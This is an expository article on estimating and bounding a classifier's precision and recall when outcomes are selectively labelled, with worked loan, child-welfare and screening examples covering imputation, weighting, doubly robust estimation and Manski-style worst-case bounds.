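# Bounding a classifier's precision and recall with instrumental variables when some outcomes are never observed

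## Why a model's accuracy cannot be read from selectively labelled data

Data are selectively labelled when the outcome of a case is recorded only if someone made a certain decision about it. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan. Much of the data that banks, courts and hospitals use to judge predictive models has this gap, which affects two of the most widely quoted measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out positive (a default, say), and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. Both depend on cases whose outcomes were never observed, so neither can be computed from the record alone. Analysts can often still work out a range in which each must lie, and differences between decision makers who handled comparable cases can narrow that range.

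Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to find out whether machine predictions improve on human decisions, but those human decisions had determined which outcomes they could see. They proposed a method called contraction, which makes the comparison by exploiting differences between human decision makers. Economists had been working on the underlying difficulty since the 1970s, as sample selection.

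### Lending, pretrial release and medical testing

D'Amour (2025) gives a lending example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawn from consulting for a microlending company. Loan officers decided on applications, and the company recorded repayment on the loans they approved. When the model predicted default for a borrower an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the model predicted repayment for an applicant an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company therefore could not check the model's predictions for the additional applicants it would have approved, which made it hard to weigh wider access to credit against the company's solvency.

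In pretrial release, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court then sees whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits a new offence, but it cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

When doctors decide which patients to test for a disease, the hospital has results only for the patients tested, and some of the others may be ill. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses the UK Biobank records of 54,746 younger women. Within ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers took the rate among all the women to be 2%, based on published statistics. If that is right, the rate among the untested women must be about 1%, a third of the rate among the tested.

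Loan officers and judges tend to reveal the outcomes of people who look safe, whereas doctors tend to reveal those of people who look ill. The observed cases can therefore be better or worse risks than the unobserved ones, depending on the field. Balachandar and colleagues point out that selective labelling also occurs in hiring, insurance, tax auditing and wildlife protection.

### Notation

For each case, X denotes the recorded covariates a model can use, such as income and past arrears, or age and criminal record. D is the past selection decision, which determines whether the outcome is observed. D=1 if it is (the bank lent, the judge released, the doctor tested) and D=0 if it is not. Y* is the true outcome under the decision that reveals it, 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. For a refused applicant, Y* indicates whether she would have defaulted if the bank had lent to her.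 The data contain only the observed outcome, Y = D × Y*.

Because of that product, Y is 0 both for a borrower who repaid and for an applicant who never had a loan, so an analyst who ignores D will wrongly count every refused applicant as having repaid.

The notation Y* assumes that the outcome of a case can depend on the decision made in that case, but not on how that decision was reached or on the decisions in other cases. D'Amour spells out this assumption in discussing work by Ben-Michael and co-authors. It is somewhat harder to defend when one loan officer would grant a loan only at a higher interest rate than another officer would.

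The model gives each case a score s(X), usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the predicted chance of a positive outcome. Its user picks a threshold t and flags every case with s(X) ≥ t. The score depends only on X, which the analyst has for everyone, so the analyst can score refused applicants and apply the threshold to them as well as to approved ones.

### Precision and recall

With this notation the two measures are:

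- precision = P(Y*=1 | s(X) ≥ t)
- recall = P(s(X) ≥ t | Y*=1)

Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is one kind of positive-class performance. Positive-class performance, E[b(X) | Y*=1], is the average value of a function b(X) among the truly positive cases. b(X) can be any function of the recorded covariates, but it typically uses the score. If b(X) is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest, the average is recall. If b(X) is the score itself, the average is called the generalized true positive rate.

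Precision is not a member of this family, whatever the phrase "positive-class performance" may suggest. It conditions on the flag and averages the outcome, whereas positive-class performance conditions on the outcome and averages something about the score. This matters for what follows, as one can see by writing both measures as fractions:

- precision = P(flagged and Y*=1) / P(flagged)
- recall = P(flagged and Y*=1) / P(Y*=1)

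Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of flagged cases that are truly positive. Precision divides it by the number of flagged cases, which is known, while recall divides it by the number of truly positive cases, which includes some whose outcomes are hidden. Missing outcomes therefore affect precision only when they belong to flagged cases, but they affect recall whether or not the case was flagged. An extra hidden default raises recall if the model flagged that applicant and lowers it if the model did not.

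### What selection does to the two measures

The obvious shortcut is to compute both figures on the selected cases and leave it at that. For precision, the error that results has a simple form. True precision minus precision among the selected cases equals

P(D=0 | flagged) × [P(Y*=1 | D=0, flagged) − P(Y*=1 | D=1, flagged)].

The shortcut is therefore harmless if the decision makers selected nearly all the flagged cases, or if the flagged cases they passed over were exactly as risky as the ones they selected. The trouble with relying on equal risk is that people act on things the data lack. A doctor can see how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks, to take the examples that Balachandar and colleagues give, and neither reaches the dataset. An officer may notice an evasive answer. If such impressions carry any information about the outcome, then two applicants with the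 same X will differ in their chance of default according to whether the officer approved them. (Unconfoundedness is the name of the assumption that they do not.)

An invented example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans and a model flags 400 of them. Officers approve 100 of the flagged applicants, of whom 20 default, and 500 of the 600 others, of whom 25 default. On the approved loans, precision is 20/100, or 20%, and recall is 20/45, or 44%. Nobody knows how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. Here are some possibilities, each of which fits the records perfectly:

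| The refused applicants | Would-be defaults among the 300 flagged | Would-be defaults among the 100 unflagged | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As risky as approved applicants with the same flag | 60 | 5 | 20% | 73% |
| Riskier, because officers spotted dangers that the data lack | 180 | 20 | 50% | 82% |
| Safer than the approved if flagged, much riskier if not | 30 | 50 | 12.5% | 40% |

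If the refused applicants were no riskier than approved ones with the same flag, precision comes out right. Recall is still wrong by almost 30 percentage points. The officers approved few flagged applicants, so the approved loans contain few flagged defaulters for the model to get credit for. In general, recall among the selected cases equals true recall multiplied by

P(D=1 | flagged, Y*=1) / P(D=1 | Y*=1),

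and it is too low whenever officers approve flagged defaulters less often than they approve defaulters as a whole. One would expect exactly that if the officers and the model respond to the same warning signs.

An analyst can sometimes correct this distortion by giving more weight to the kinds of applicant that officers seldom approved. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when decision makers have no unrecorded information. If officers refuse every applicant of some kind, there are no recorded outcomes for that kind to reweight. If officers do have unrecorded information, reweighting approved loans cannot recover what officers learned from it about the people they refused.

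The shortcut can also make a model look better than it is. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) mention defendants who were denied bail and would not have reoffended. If the model flags these defendants, the recorded outcomes do not include the false alarms. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, and Liu and colleagues warn that the documentation required under the Act may omit the outcomes that matter most for policy.

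### Why a larger sample does not help

If every number in the loan example were a million times larger, we could estimate the 20% and the 44% from the approved loans to several decimal places, but every row of the table would fit the records as well as it does now.

The distinction at work here is between sampling error and failure of identification. Sampling error arises because a sample never mirrors its population exactly, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. Identification, as Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains, concerns the difficulties that persist "when sample size grows without bound". More applications to the same officers bring more refusals along with more loans. For cases with the same recorded covariates, the laws of probability give

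P(Y*=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y*=1 | D=1, X) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y*=1 | D=0, X).

With enough data, we can precisely estimate every term on the right-hand side except P(Y*=1 | D=0, X), the positive rate among the unselected. The data contain no information about that rate, however large the sample.

According to Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), until the early 1970s researchers almost always handled missing outcomes by assuming that unselected cases have the same average outcome as selected cases with the same covariates. James Heckman's selection model, from papers of 1976 and 1979, replaced this assumption. It has one equation for selection and another for the outcome, and it allows the unobserved terms in the two equations to be correlated but assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution. The model gives a single answer, but as Balachandar and colleagues note, without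 further constraints only the assumed form of the equations identifies it, and only weakly.

Manski's paper instead assumed nothing about selection. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so setting the unknown rate to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible overall rates. The paper illustrated this with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Investigators interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 then had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share with a home was 21/106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63/106, or 59%. Investigators lost track of 17 of the 31 women, and the range for women ran from 10% to 65%. In each case the width of the range equals the share of people who went missing.

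A range of this sort is an identified set, meaning all the values of a quantity that fit both the observed data and the stated assumptions. If the set contains a single value, the quantity is point-identified. The end points of the set are sharp bounds, which means nobody can tighten them without more data or further assumptions. A correct range need not be sharp, since it may include values that the data already rule out. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives an example that bounds the whole distribution of a partly observed variable. The bounds at any single point of the distribution are sharp, but the band they form includes some distributions that could not be the true one.

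A reported range still has sampling error. The Minneapolis survey was small, so 20% and 59% are estimates of the end points for the city's homeless men. A bigger survey would make both end points more certain, but it would narrow the range only if the investigators lost touch with a smaller share of the men.

### The instrument

Disagreement between decision makers can also narrow the range. Suppose a bank assigns applications to officers at random, and one officer approves 80% of them while a stricter colleague approves 50%. Because assignment is random, both officers' applicants include the same share of would-be defaulters, apart from sampling error. Only 20% of outcomes are missing for the lenient officer, so that officer's records confine the default rate to a range 20 percentage points wide. The same range must then hold for the strict officer's applicants, even though half of their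 outcomes are missing. The officer's identity is an instrument, written Z, which is a variable that affects the selection decision but is unrelated to the true outcome among cases with the same recorded data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses an instrument of this kind. Real institutions seldom assign cases strictly at random, and the bail data that Lakkaraju and colleagues used came from judges whose assignment to cases was only approximately random.

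## Counterfactual risk assessment when recorded data explain the decisions

Precision and recall can each be estimated as a single number, rather than a range, if the recorded covariates account for everything that connects past decisions with outcomes. Labelled cases can then stand in for unlabelled ones with the same covariates. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that computer scientists' methods for selectively labelled data assume this. Their paper relaxes the assumption but reuses many of the same techniques.

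### Predicting what happened and predicting what would happen

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation ("screen in" the call) or not ("screen it out"). Suppose a county trains a model on all its past calls to predict whether someone will report the same family again within six months. The records show what happens without an investigation for screened-out calls, but for screened-in calls they show what happened after an investigation, which may have brought the family help.

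The call worker wants to know how likely another report is if nobody investigates. So Y* here is a new report without an investigation, and D=1 means that the county screened the call out. The situation differs a little from lending, because the county has an outcome for every call. For the investigated families, though, it is the outcome of the wrong decision. A model trained on everything blends the two:

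P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y*=1 | D=1, X) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | D=0, X).

If investigations work, the last term is low for the families they helped, and the model gives those families low scores. A worker who trusted the scores would fail to investigate the families who would benefit most. Testing the model on other past calls does not reveal this mistake, because investigations lowered the recorded outcomes in the test data too.

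Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, call a model that estimates P(Y=1 | X) observational and one that estimates P(Y*=1 | X) counterfactual. They first compared the two on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcome both with and without the intervention. Without it, 40% of cases would have ended badly. The intervention cut each case's risk by 90%, and riskier cases received it more often, so only 17% ended badly in the simulated records. The observational model performed better when evaluated on the recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model performed better when evaluated on the outcomes that would have occurred without the intervention.

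They then evaluated the same two models in three ways on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 recorded features. The observational model looked better on the recorded outcomes, and the two models looked equally good on screened-out calls alone. The counterfactual model did better in a doubly robust evaluation, which corrects for how the county chose which calls to investigate. It ranked families better by risk, and its scores were closer to the estimated rates.

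Nobody knows the true answer for the real calls, so the researchers compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. After investigating a family, social workers may offer services or place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, the families of placed children should have the highest scores. The counterfactual model's scores rose with the level of intervention, whereas the observational model rated a larger share of screened-out calls as high-risk than of any other group. With half of all calls screened in, the observational model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, while the counterfactual model would have screened in 73% of them. These checks are useful, but they treat social workers' decisions as the standard, so they cannot reveal risks that social workers miss.

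The choice of outcome also affects comparisons between groups. In the simulation, 71% of one group and 40% of the other received the intervention, and the counterfactual model's generalized true positive rate was 0.50 for both. The researchers then applied a standard fairness correction, which adjusts scores until error rates on the recorded outcomes match. Measured on Y*, the rate fell to 0.42 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. They prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on Y* only under balance conditions, which they think are unlikely to hold in practice.

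### Unconfoundedness and overlap

To estimate anything about Y* from such data, Coston, Mishler and colleagues need two main assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires D and Y* to be independent given X, or equivalently

P(Y*=1 | D=0, X=x) = P(Y*=1 | D=1, X=x) for every x.

Under this assumption, officers can still follow a rule, such as refusing everyone with large debts, as long as whatever makes them approve one of two applicants with identical records and refuse the other does not help predict default. The assumption is also called exchangeability, ignorability or selection on observables, and in this setting it amounts to outcomes being "missing at random".

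Overlap, also called positivity, requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection. If p(x) denotes P(D=1 | X=x), overlap means that p(x) > 0 for every x that occurs. Strict overlap, which Rambachan and colleagues assume, requires p(x) to exceed some fixed positive number for all such x. Only low values of p(x) are a problem here, because a bank that approves every applicant of some kind observes all of those applicants' outcomes.

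Coston, Mishler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that violate overlap, since no one needs a risk score when the decision is already certain. That seems reasonable for a tool that assists call workers, but much less so for a lender that wants a model in order to approve the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

The two assumptions are also in tension. Recording more about each case makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, it also makes the decision more predictable, which pushes p(x) towards 0 or 1. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap limits how far selected and unselected cases can differ in their average covariates, and that this limit tightens as the number of covariates grows.

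If both assumptions hold, the rest is short. Let m(x) = P(Y*=1 | D=1, X=x) be the positive rate among labelled cases with covariates x. Overlap ensures that there are such cases, and unconfoundedness makes m(x) the positive rate among all cases with those covariates. Let F be 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest. Since F depends only on X,

- precision = E[m(X) | F=1]
- recall = E[F × m(X)] / E[m(X)]

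and the analyst can estimate every term on the right from the data.

### Filling in, weighting, and doing both

There are three usual ways to turn these formulas into estimates. The invented loan example can illustrate all three if the flag is the only covariate. Officers approved 100 of the 400 flagged applicants, and 20 of those 100 defaulted. They also approved 500 of the 600 unflagged applicants, and 25 of those 500 defaulted.

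The analyst can fit a regression, m(x), on the approved loans and use its predictions in place of the outcomes for every applicant, approved or not. Among approved loans, the default rate is 20% for those flagged and 5% for the others, so the estimate is 80 would-be defaults among the 400 flagged applicants and 30 among the 600 others. Estimated precision is 80/400, or 20%, and estimated recall is 80/110, or 73%.

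Filling in missing outcomes depends entirely on the regression. If the analyst uses the model under evaluation as that regression, the assessment is circular, and the model's scores will always look perfectly calibrated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem, as its main validation assumes that its estimated treatment effects are correct. Weighting would have avoided the circularity, but the paper's data supported neither overlap nor unconfoundedness.

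Inverse-probability weighting uses only observed outcomes and counts each labelled case 1/p(x) times. Officers approved a quarter of the flagged applicants, so each approved one counts four times, and the 20 defaults among them become 80. The 25 defaults among the unflagged applicants count 1.2 times each and become 30. This works in general because, given X, the average of D × Y / p(X) is p(X) × m(X) / p(X), which is m(X).

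Weighting becomes unreliable when selection probabilities are small. A case with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times, so a few such cases can greatly change the estimate. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) uses weighting to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had assigned refugees to locations. The historical assignment was random, which is a rare advantage, but the paper also tries pooling all locations with an assignment probability below 1% to keep the weights from becoming too large.

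The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It gives each case the value

m(X) + D/p(X) × (Y − m(X)).

Each case's value is the regression's prediction plus a correction. The correction is zero for unlabelled cases. For a labelled case, it is the outcome minus the prediction, scaled up because the case also represents similar cases without labels. Precision is the average of these values among flagged cases, and recall is their sum over flagged cases divided by their sum over all cases.

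Suppose now that the analyst gets something wrong about the flagged applicants. The regression might put their default rate at 10% instead of 20%, or the selection model might put their chance of approval at 50% instead of 25%. The estimated number of would-be defaults among them, which should be 80, comes out as follows:

| Default rate used | Chance of approval used | Filling in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
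|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (right) | 25% (right) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% (wrong) | 25% (right) | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 20% (right) | 50% (wrong) | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 40 | 40 | 60 |

If only the estimated default rate is wrong, the regression predicts 40 defaults among all flagged applicants and 10 among the 100 who got loans, but 20 of those 100 defaulted. Each of the ten missed defaults counts four times, which adds the missing 40. If only the estimated chance of approval is wrong, the weights are wrong too, but the prediction errors they multiply add up to zero.

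The algebra is the same in general. Let m̂ and p̂ be the estimates of m and p. Among cases with covariates x, the doubly robust value is off on average by

(p(x)/p̂(x) − 1) × (m(x) − m̂(x)).

If the estimate of either p or m is right, its error is zero, and so is the product of the two errors. If both estimates are slightly wrong, the product is smaller than either error. For example, if the estimate of p is off by a tenth and the estimate of m is off by two percentage points, the resulting error is only about 0.2 percentage points. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for both estimates and still get usable confidence intervals, provided they fit the models on separate data.

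A doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than filling in when both of its models are wrong. If the analyst used a 10% chance of approval, when the truth is 25%, along with the wrong default rate, the doubly robust estimate would be 140 defaults, which is further from 80 than the 40 that filling in gives. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) reports a simulation in which both models were wrong but looked reasonable, with fitted values that correlated at about 0.9 with the correct ones. None of the doubly robust methods tested beat plain regression, and every method that used inverse probabilities did worse when some estimated probabilities were small. Coston, Mishler and colleagues' simulation was an easier test because both of their models had the correct form.

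### Runtime confounding

Sometimes the historical data contain everything that mattered to the decision, but the deployed model uses only part of it. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) call this runtime confounding in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. In child welfare, for example, a county records what the caller alleges, but its software cannot process the call in time for the score. The county may also want to keep race out of the model even if call workers' decisions depended on it. A university may prefer a simple formula based on grades to one that also uses notes from meetings with advisers.

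Let X consist of V, the covariates that the deployed model may use, and Z, the others. Decisions are unconfounded given V and Z, but not given V alone. The common practice is to delete Z and train on the labelled cases with V. Suppose two families have the same history in county records, but one caller reports that a child is in immediate danger. The worker will probably investigate that family, so the screened-out calls contain mostly milder allegations. A model trained on those calls with V alone will understate the risk of leaving families with that history uninvestigated.

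The remedy is to use Z in training and drop it afterwards. The analyst fits m(v, z) on the labelled cases, uses it to predict an outcome for every case, labelled or not, and then regresses these predictions on V. The final model needs only V, but it reflects the mix of allegations among all calls rather than among screened-out calls. The doubly robust version regresses the corrected values on V instead of the plain predictions.

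In simulations with 500 covariates, 400 of them available to the deployed model, the common practice had a mean squared error of 16.6, compared with 12.3 for the two-step regression and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. The common practice sometimes did best when there was little confounding. On the Allegheny County calls, the researchers predicted whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated, with race and the allegations as Z. They estimated the error at 0.290 for the common practice, 0.249 for the two-step regression and 0.248 for the doubly robust version, with the last two too close to tell which method did better.

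Anyone estimating precision and recall should keep the columns that the model ignores, because m and p should use all the information the decision makers had, even though the flag may depend on V alone. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends this idea to prediction intervals for individual cases.

### Evaluation as a question about interventions

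In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) treat deploying a model as an intervention itself. They argue that evaluations should examine how predictions change decisions and outcomes, since an accurate model may change neither if staff ignore it. They place counterfactual risk models between ordinary prediction and rules that select the people an intervention would help most.

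Recall on Y* measures the share of high-risk people a model finds, some of whom may gain nothing from the intervention. One could instead measure what share of the people who would benefit from the intervention receive it. But that share depends on each person's outcomes both with and without the intervention, and nobody ever observes both. Even under perfect unconfoundedness, the data do not determine this share without a further assumption, such as that the intervention never makes anyone worse off.

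A hospital may also want to evaluate a model before adopting it, when it has no outcomes of its own. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the doubly robust estimator to this case by giving more weight to the kinds of patient common in the new hospital. They assume that patients with the same covariates have the same risk in both places. Using US intensive-care records, where a result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, they estimated the error of a model trained at one hospital at three others with different patients. For one cardiac marker, correcting only for selective labels gave a markedly lower error estimate than their full method at two of the three. No one can check which estimate is closer to the truth for real patients, but in simulations built on the same records, their method was the least biased.

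### When the decision maker saw something unrecorded

This approach fails if the people who made the decisions knew something relevant that the data lack. Loan officers and judges may have such knowledge, and Rambachan and colleagues point out that loan applicants may too. A bank sees whether an applicant defaults only if the applicant accepts its offer, and applicants know things about their own prospects that application forms don't record.

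All three estimators target m(x), the positive rate among labelled cases, so they share an error that remains even if the regression and the selection model are both exactly right. In the version of the loan example where officers had noticed risks that were not recorded in the data, true precision was 50%, but all three estimators would give 20%. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded variable that affected both labelling and outcomes, the bias of every estimator they tried grew with the strength of that variable.

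An analyst cannot tell from the data whether unconfoundedness holds. In the loan example, it holds if refused applicants were as risky as approved ones with the same flag and fails if they were riskier, but the bank's records are the same either way, so any test run on them gives the same result. This is true of all selectively labelled data, because the unknown rate could always equal m(x). Predicting held-out loans well doesn't show that unconfoundedness holds either, because the held-out loans are approved loans too.

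Statisticians have a more general version of this result. As *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) recounts, Molenberghs and co-authors showed in 2008 that every missing-at-random model has a counterpart that is not missing at random and gives the observed data the same likelihood. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) note in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that the tests researchers use rely on something extra, such as an instrument or a restriction on the form of the model.

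Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova therefore leave the judgement to experts who know in detail how the decisions were made. Experts can also guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses for patients after cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions left some patients' potential for recovery unknown. It evaluates the model with the usual measures where the outcome is certain and against clinicians' guesses where it is not. The guesses add information that the labelled data lack, but they may repeat the errors of the clinicians who made the original decisions. For judges who may see more than the record contains, Liu, Molinari and Velez derive the range of answers that the data allow instead of a single answer.

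## Bounds on precision and recall without further assumptions

An analyst can bound precision and recall without assuming anything about why officers approved some applicants and refused others, because each refused applicant either would have defaulted or would have repaid. The bounds are the lowest and highest values each measure takes across all possible ways of filling in the missing outcomes. The analyst can find these extremes with a little algebra instead of trying every combination.

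### The positive rate for each kind of case

The bound that Manski applied to the homeless men of Minneapolis also holds among cases with the same covariates:

P(Y=1, D=1 | X=x) ≤ P(Y*=1 | X=x) ≤ P(Y=1, D=1 | X=x) + P(D=0 | X=x).

If officers approve 80% of some kind of applicant and 10% of those approved default, then 8% of all such applicants are known defaulters and the outcomes of another 20% are unknown. The default rate among all such applicants is therefore between a lower limit, L(x), of 8% and an upper limit, U(x), of 28%.

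The gap between the limits is P(D=0 | X=x). Researchers routinely estimate selection probabilities, so they can easily tell how informative the bound will be, as Manski points out. The gap varies with x. In the Minneapolis survey, 89 men reported the pay from their best job ever, and the investigators had generally lost touch with a larger share of the better-paid men. For men whose best job had paid $50 a week, the estimated bounds on the share with a home six months later were 24% and 55%. For men whose best job had paid $600 a week, they were 23% and 66%.

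The bound requires neither unconfoundedness nor overlap. If a bank refused every applicant with features x, L(x) is correctly 0 and U(x) is correctly 1, because the bank observed none of their outcomes. The bound does require accurate records and the earlier assumption that one applicant's outcome doesn't depend on the decisions about others.

Although such bounds are simple, economists did not write them down until the late 1980s. Manski suggests this was because they were fixated on single answers and thought bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative.

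*Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) describes the version of these bounds for treatment effects, which Manski published in 1990. The effect of a treatment is the difference between the average outcome with it and the average outcome without it, but each person's outcome is observed in only one of these two cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is therefore 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. Selective labels are a more favourable case, because precision and recall involve only the outcome under D=1.

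### Limits for precision

As an example, we treat the counts from 1,000 invented loan applications as shares of a whole population, so there is no sampling error.

| | Approved and defaulted | Approved and repaid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 190 | 142 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 30 | 480 | 90 | 600 |

On the approved loans alone, precision is 68/258, or 0.264, and recall is 68/98, or 0.694.

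Precision is the average positive rate among flagged cases, so its limits are the averages of the limits on that rate:

E[L(X) | F=1] ≤ precision ≤ E[U(X) | F=1],

where F is again 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest. If none of the 142 refused applicants with a flag would have defaulted, precision is 68/400, or 0.170. If all of them would have, it is 210/400, or 0.525. The width of this range, 0.355, is the share of flagged applicants whom the officers refused.

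Using more covariates does not narrow the range here. The analyst can sort the 142 applicants by income, age and occupation, but it is still possible that every applicant in every group would have defaulted, for a total of 142 defaults. Covariates help only if the analyst also assumes something that links the unselected cases to the selected ones.

### Limits for recall

Recall is harder because the unknown rate appears twice:

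recall = E[F × P(Y*=1 | X)] / E[P(Y*=1 | X)].

Bounding the numerator and denominator of this fraction separately gives bounds that are too wide. In the example, the number of flagged defaulters is between 68 and 210, and the number of all defaulters is between 98 and 330. Dividing the lowest numerator by the highest denominator gives 68/330, or 0.206, but this counts none of the 142 flagged refusals as defaulters in the numerator and all of them in the denominator. The corresponding upper figure is 210/98, which is more than 2, although the fraction cannot exceed 1.

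Instead, let u be the number of hidden defaulters among the 142 flagged refusals and v the number among the 90 unflagged refusals. Then

recall = (68 + u) / (98 + u + v).

A larger u raises recall and a larger v lowers it, so recall is highest when u is 142 and v is 0, at 210/240, or 0.875. It is lowest when u is 0 and v is 90, at 68/188, or 0.362. In general, the upper limit uses the highest rate for flagged cases and the lowest for unflagged ones, and the lower limit does the reverse:

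- highest recall = E[F × U(X)] / (E[F × U(X)] + E[(1−F) × L(X)])
- lowest recall = E[F × L(X)] / (E[F × L(X)] + E[(1−F) × U(X)])

These bounds are sharp. Each end point, and every value in between, corresponds to a set of outcomes for the refused applicants that fits the records exactly, because the analyst can vary the hidden default rates continuously from one extreme to the other.

The figures from the approved loans alone, 0.264 for precision and 0.694 for recall, both lie inside their worst-case ranges. This is always true, because the bounds allow for the cases in which those figures are correct. Precision, for example, would be 68/258, or 0.264, if refused applicants with a flag defaulted as often as approved applicants with a flag. Worst-case bounds therefore can't prove that the figures from approved loans are wrong, but they show how far off those figures could be, which in this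 example is 26 percentage points for precision and 33 for recall.

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, reach the same bounds by imagining an oracle that chooses the missing labels so that the model is either right about every unlabelled case (the optimistic bound) or wrong about every one (the pessimistic bound). They computed the gap between these bounds for several measures with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels missing, and judged the bounds "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner".

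Their alternative is to give each missing label a probability of being positive, draw complete sets of labels many times, and report how the measure varies across the draws. They usually take the probabilities from a calibrated model, but they suggest one half as a less committal choice. If every refused applicant in the loan example has an even chance of defaulting, about 71 of the 142 who were flagged would default, and precision would nearly always fall between 0.32 and 0.38. This range is narrower than 0.170 to 0.525 only because the method treats each hidden outcome as an independent coin toss. With enough applications, the spread would shrink to almost nothing.

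Dervovic and Cashmore report that their distributions were generally right in experiments, even when the chance that a label was missing depended on the label itself. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a particular bank's officers made their choices. The wide, worst-case range and the narrow one are useful for different questions. For instance, a lender that would use the model at any precision above 0.15 needs only the worst-case range to decide.

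### Rare outcomes and one-sided testing

The bounds on recall become much wider when positive cases are rare. Suppose that only 7 of the approved applicants with a flag had defaulted, and only 3 of those without one, with the same numbers of refusals as before. The range for precision would still be about 36 percentage points wide, from 0.018 to 0.373. But recall could be anywhere from 7/100 to 149/152, or from 0.07 to 0.98, because with so few known defaulters it depends almost entirely on which refused applicants would have defaulted.

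Medical screening often has this problem. About half of the women in the UK Biobank records that Balachandar and colleagues used never had a mammogram. Without assumptions, the rate of breast cancer among all the women could be anything from about 1.5% to just over 50%. The rate would reach the top of that range only if every untested woman had breast cancer, which we can rule out from medical knowledge but not from the records.

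The bounds also depend on which cases go unobserved. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* discusses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. Suppose 1,000 men take the test, 100 are above the threshold, all 100 have a biopsy, and 30 turn out to have cancer. Precision is exactly 30%. Recall could be anywhere from about 3% (30/930), if every man below the threshold has cancer, to 100%, if none of them does.

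Statisticians call this verification bias, and they have methods for correcting it when some people with a negative test are verified. According to the paper's title, those corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* considers patients who take two tests, and uses the term "extreme verification bias" when no patient who is negative on both is verified. In that case, the share of ill patients whom the tests detect can't be estimated, but some other measures of accuracy can.

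A bank that follows its own model has the opposite problem. Suppose it refuses all 400 flagged applicants and approves the other 600, of whom 35 default. The bank has no outcomes for flagged applicants, so precision could be anything from 0 to 1, and recall anything from 0 to 400/435, or 0.92. The bounds were narrower when officers overruled the model and approved some flagged applicants, because the bank could then observe whether those applicants defaulted.

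### Other averages over the positive cases

Recall is positive-class performance with the flag as b(X). For a general b(X), write r(x) for the unknown positive rate among cases with covariates x. The analyst wants the highest and lowest values of

E[b(X) × r(X)] / E[r(X)]

over all functions r(x) that stay between L(x) and U(x). Mathematicians call this a linear-fractional program, because the top and the bottom of the fraction are both linear in r, and so are the limits on r.

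Adding a case to the positive class raises the class's average b(X) if the case's b(x) is above the current average, and lowers it if b(x) is below. The average is therefore highest when the analyst counts unselected cases with b(x) above it as positive and the rest as negative. Because the average changes as cases are added, the cut-off must equal the average that results from using it, and that average is the upper limit.

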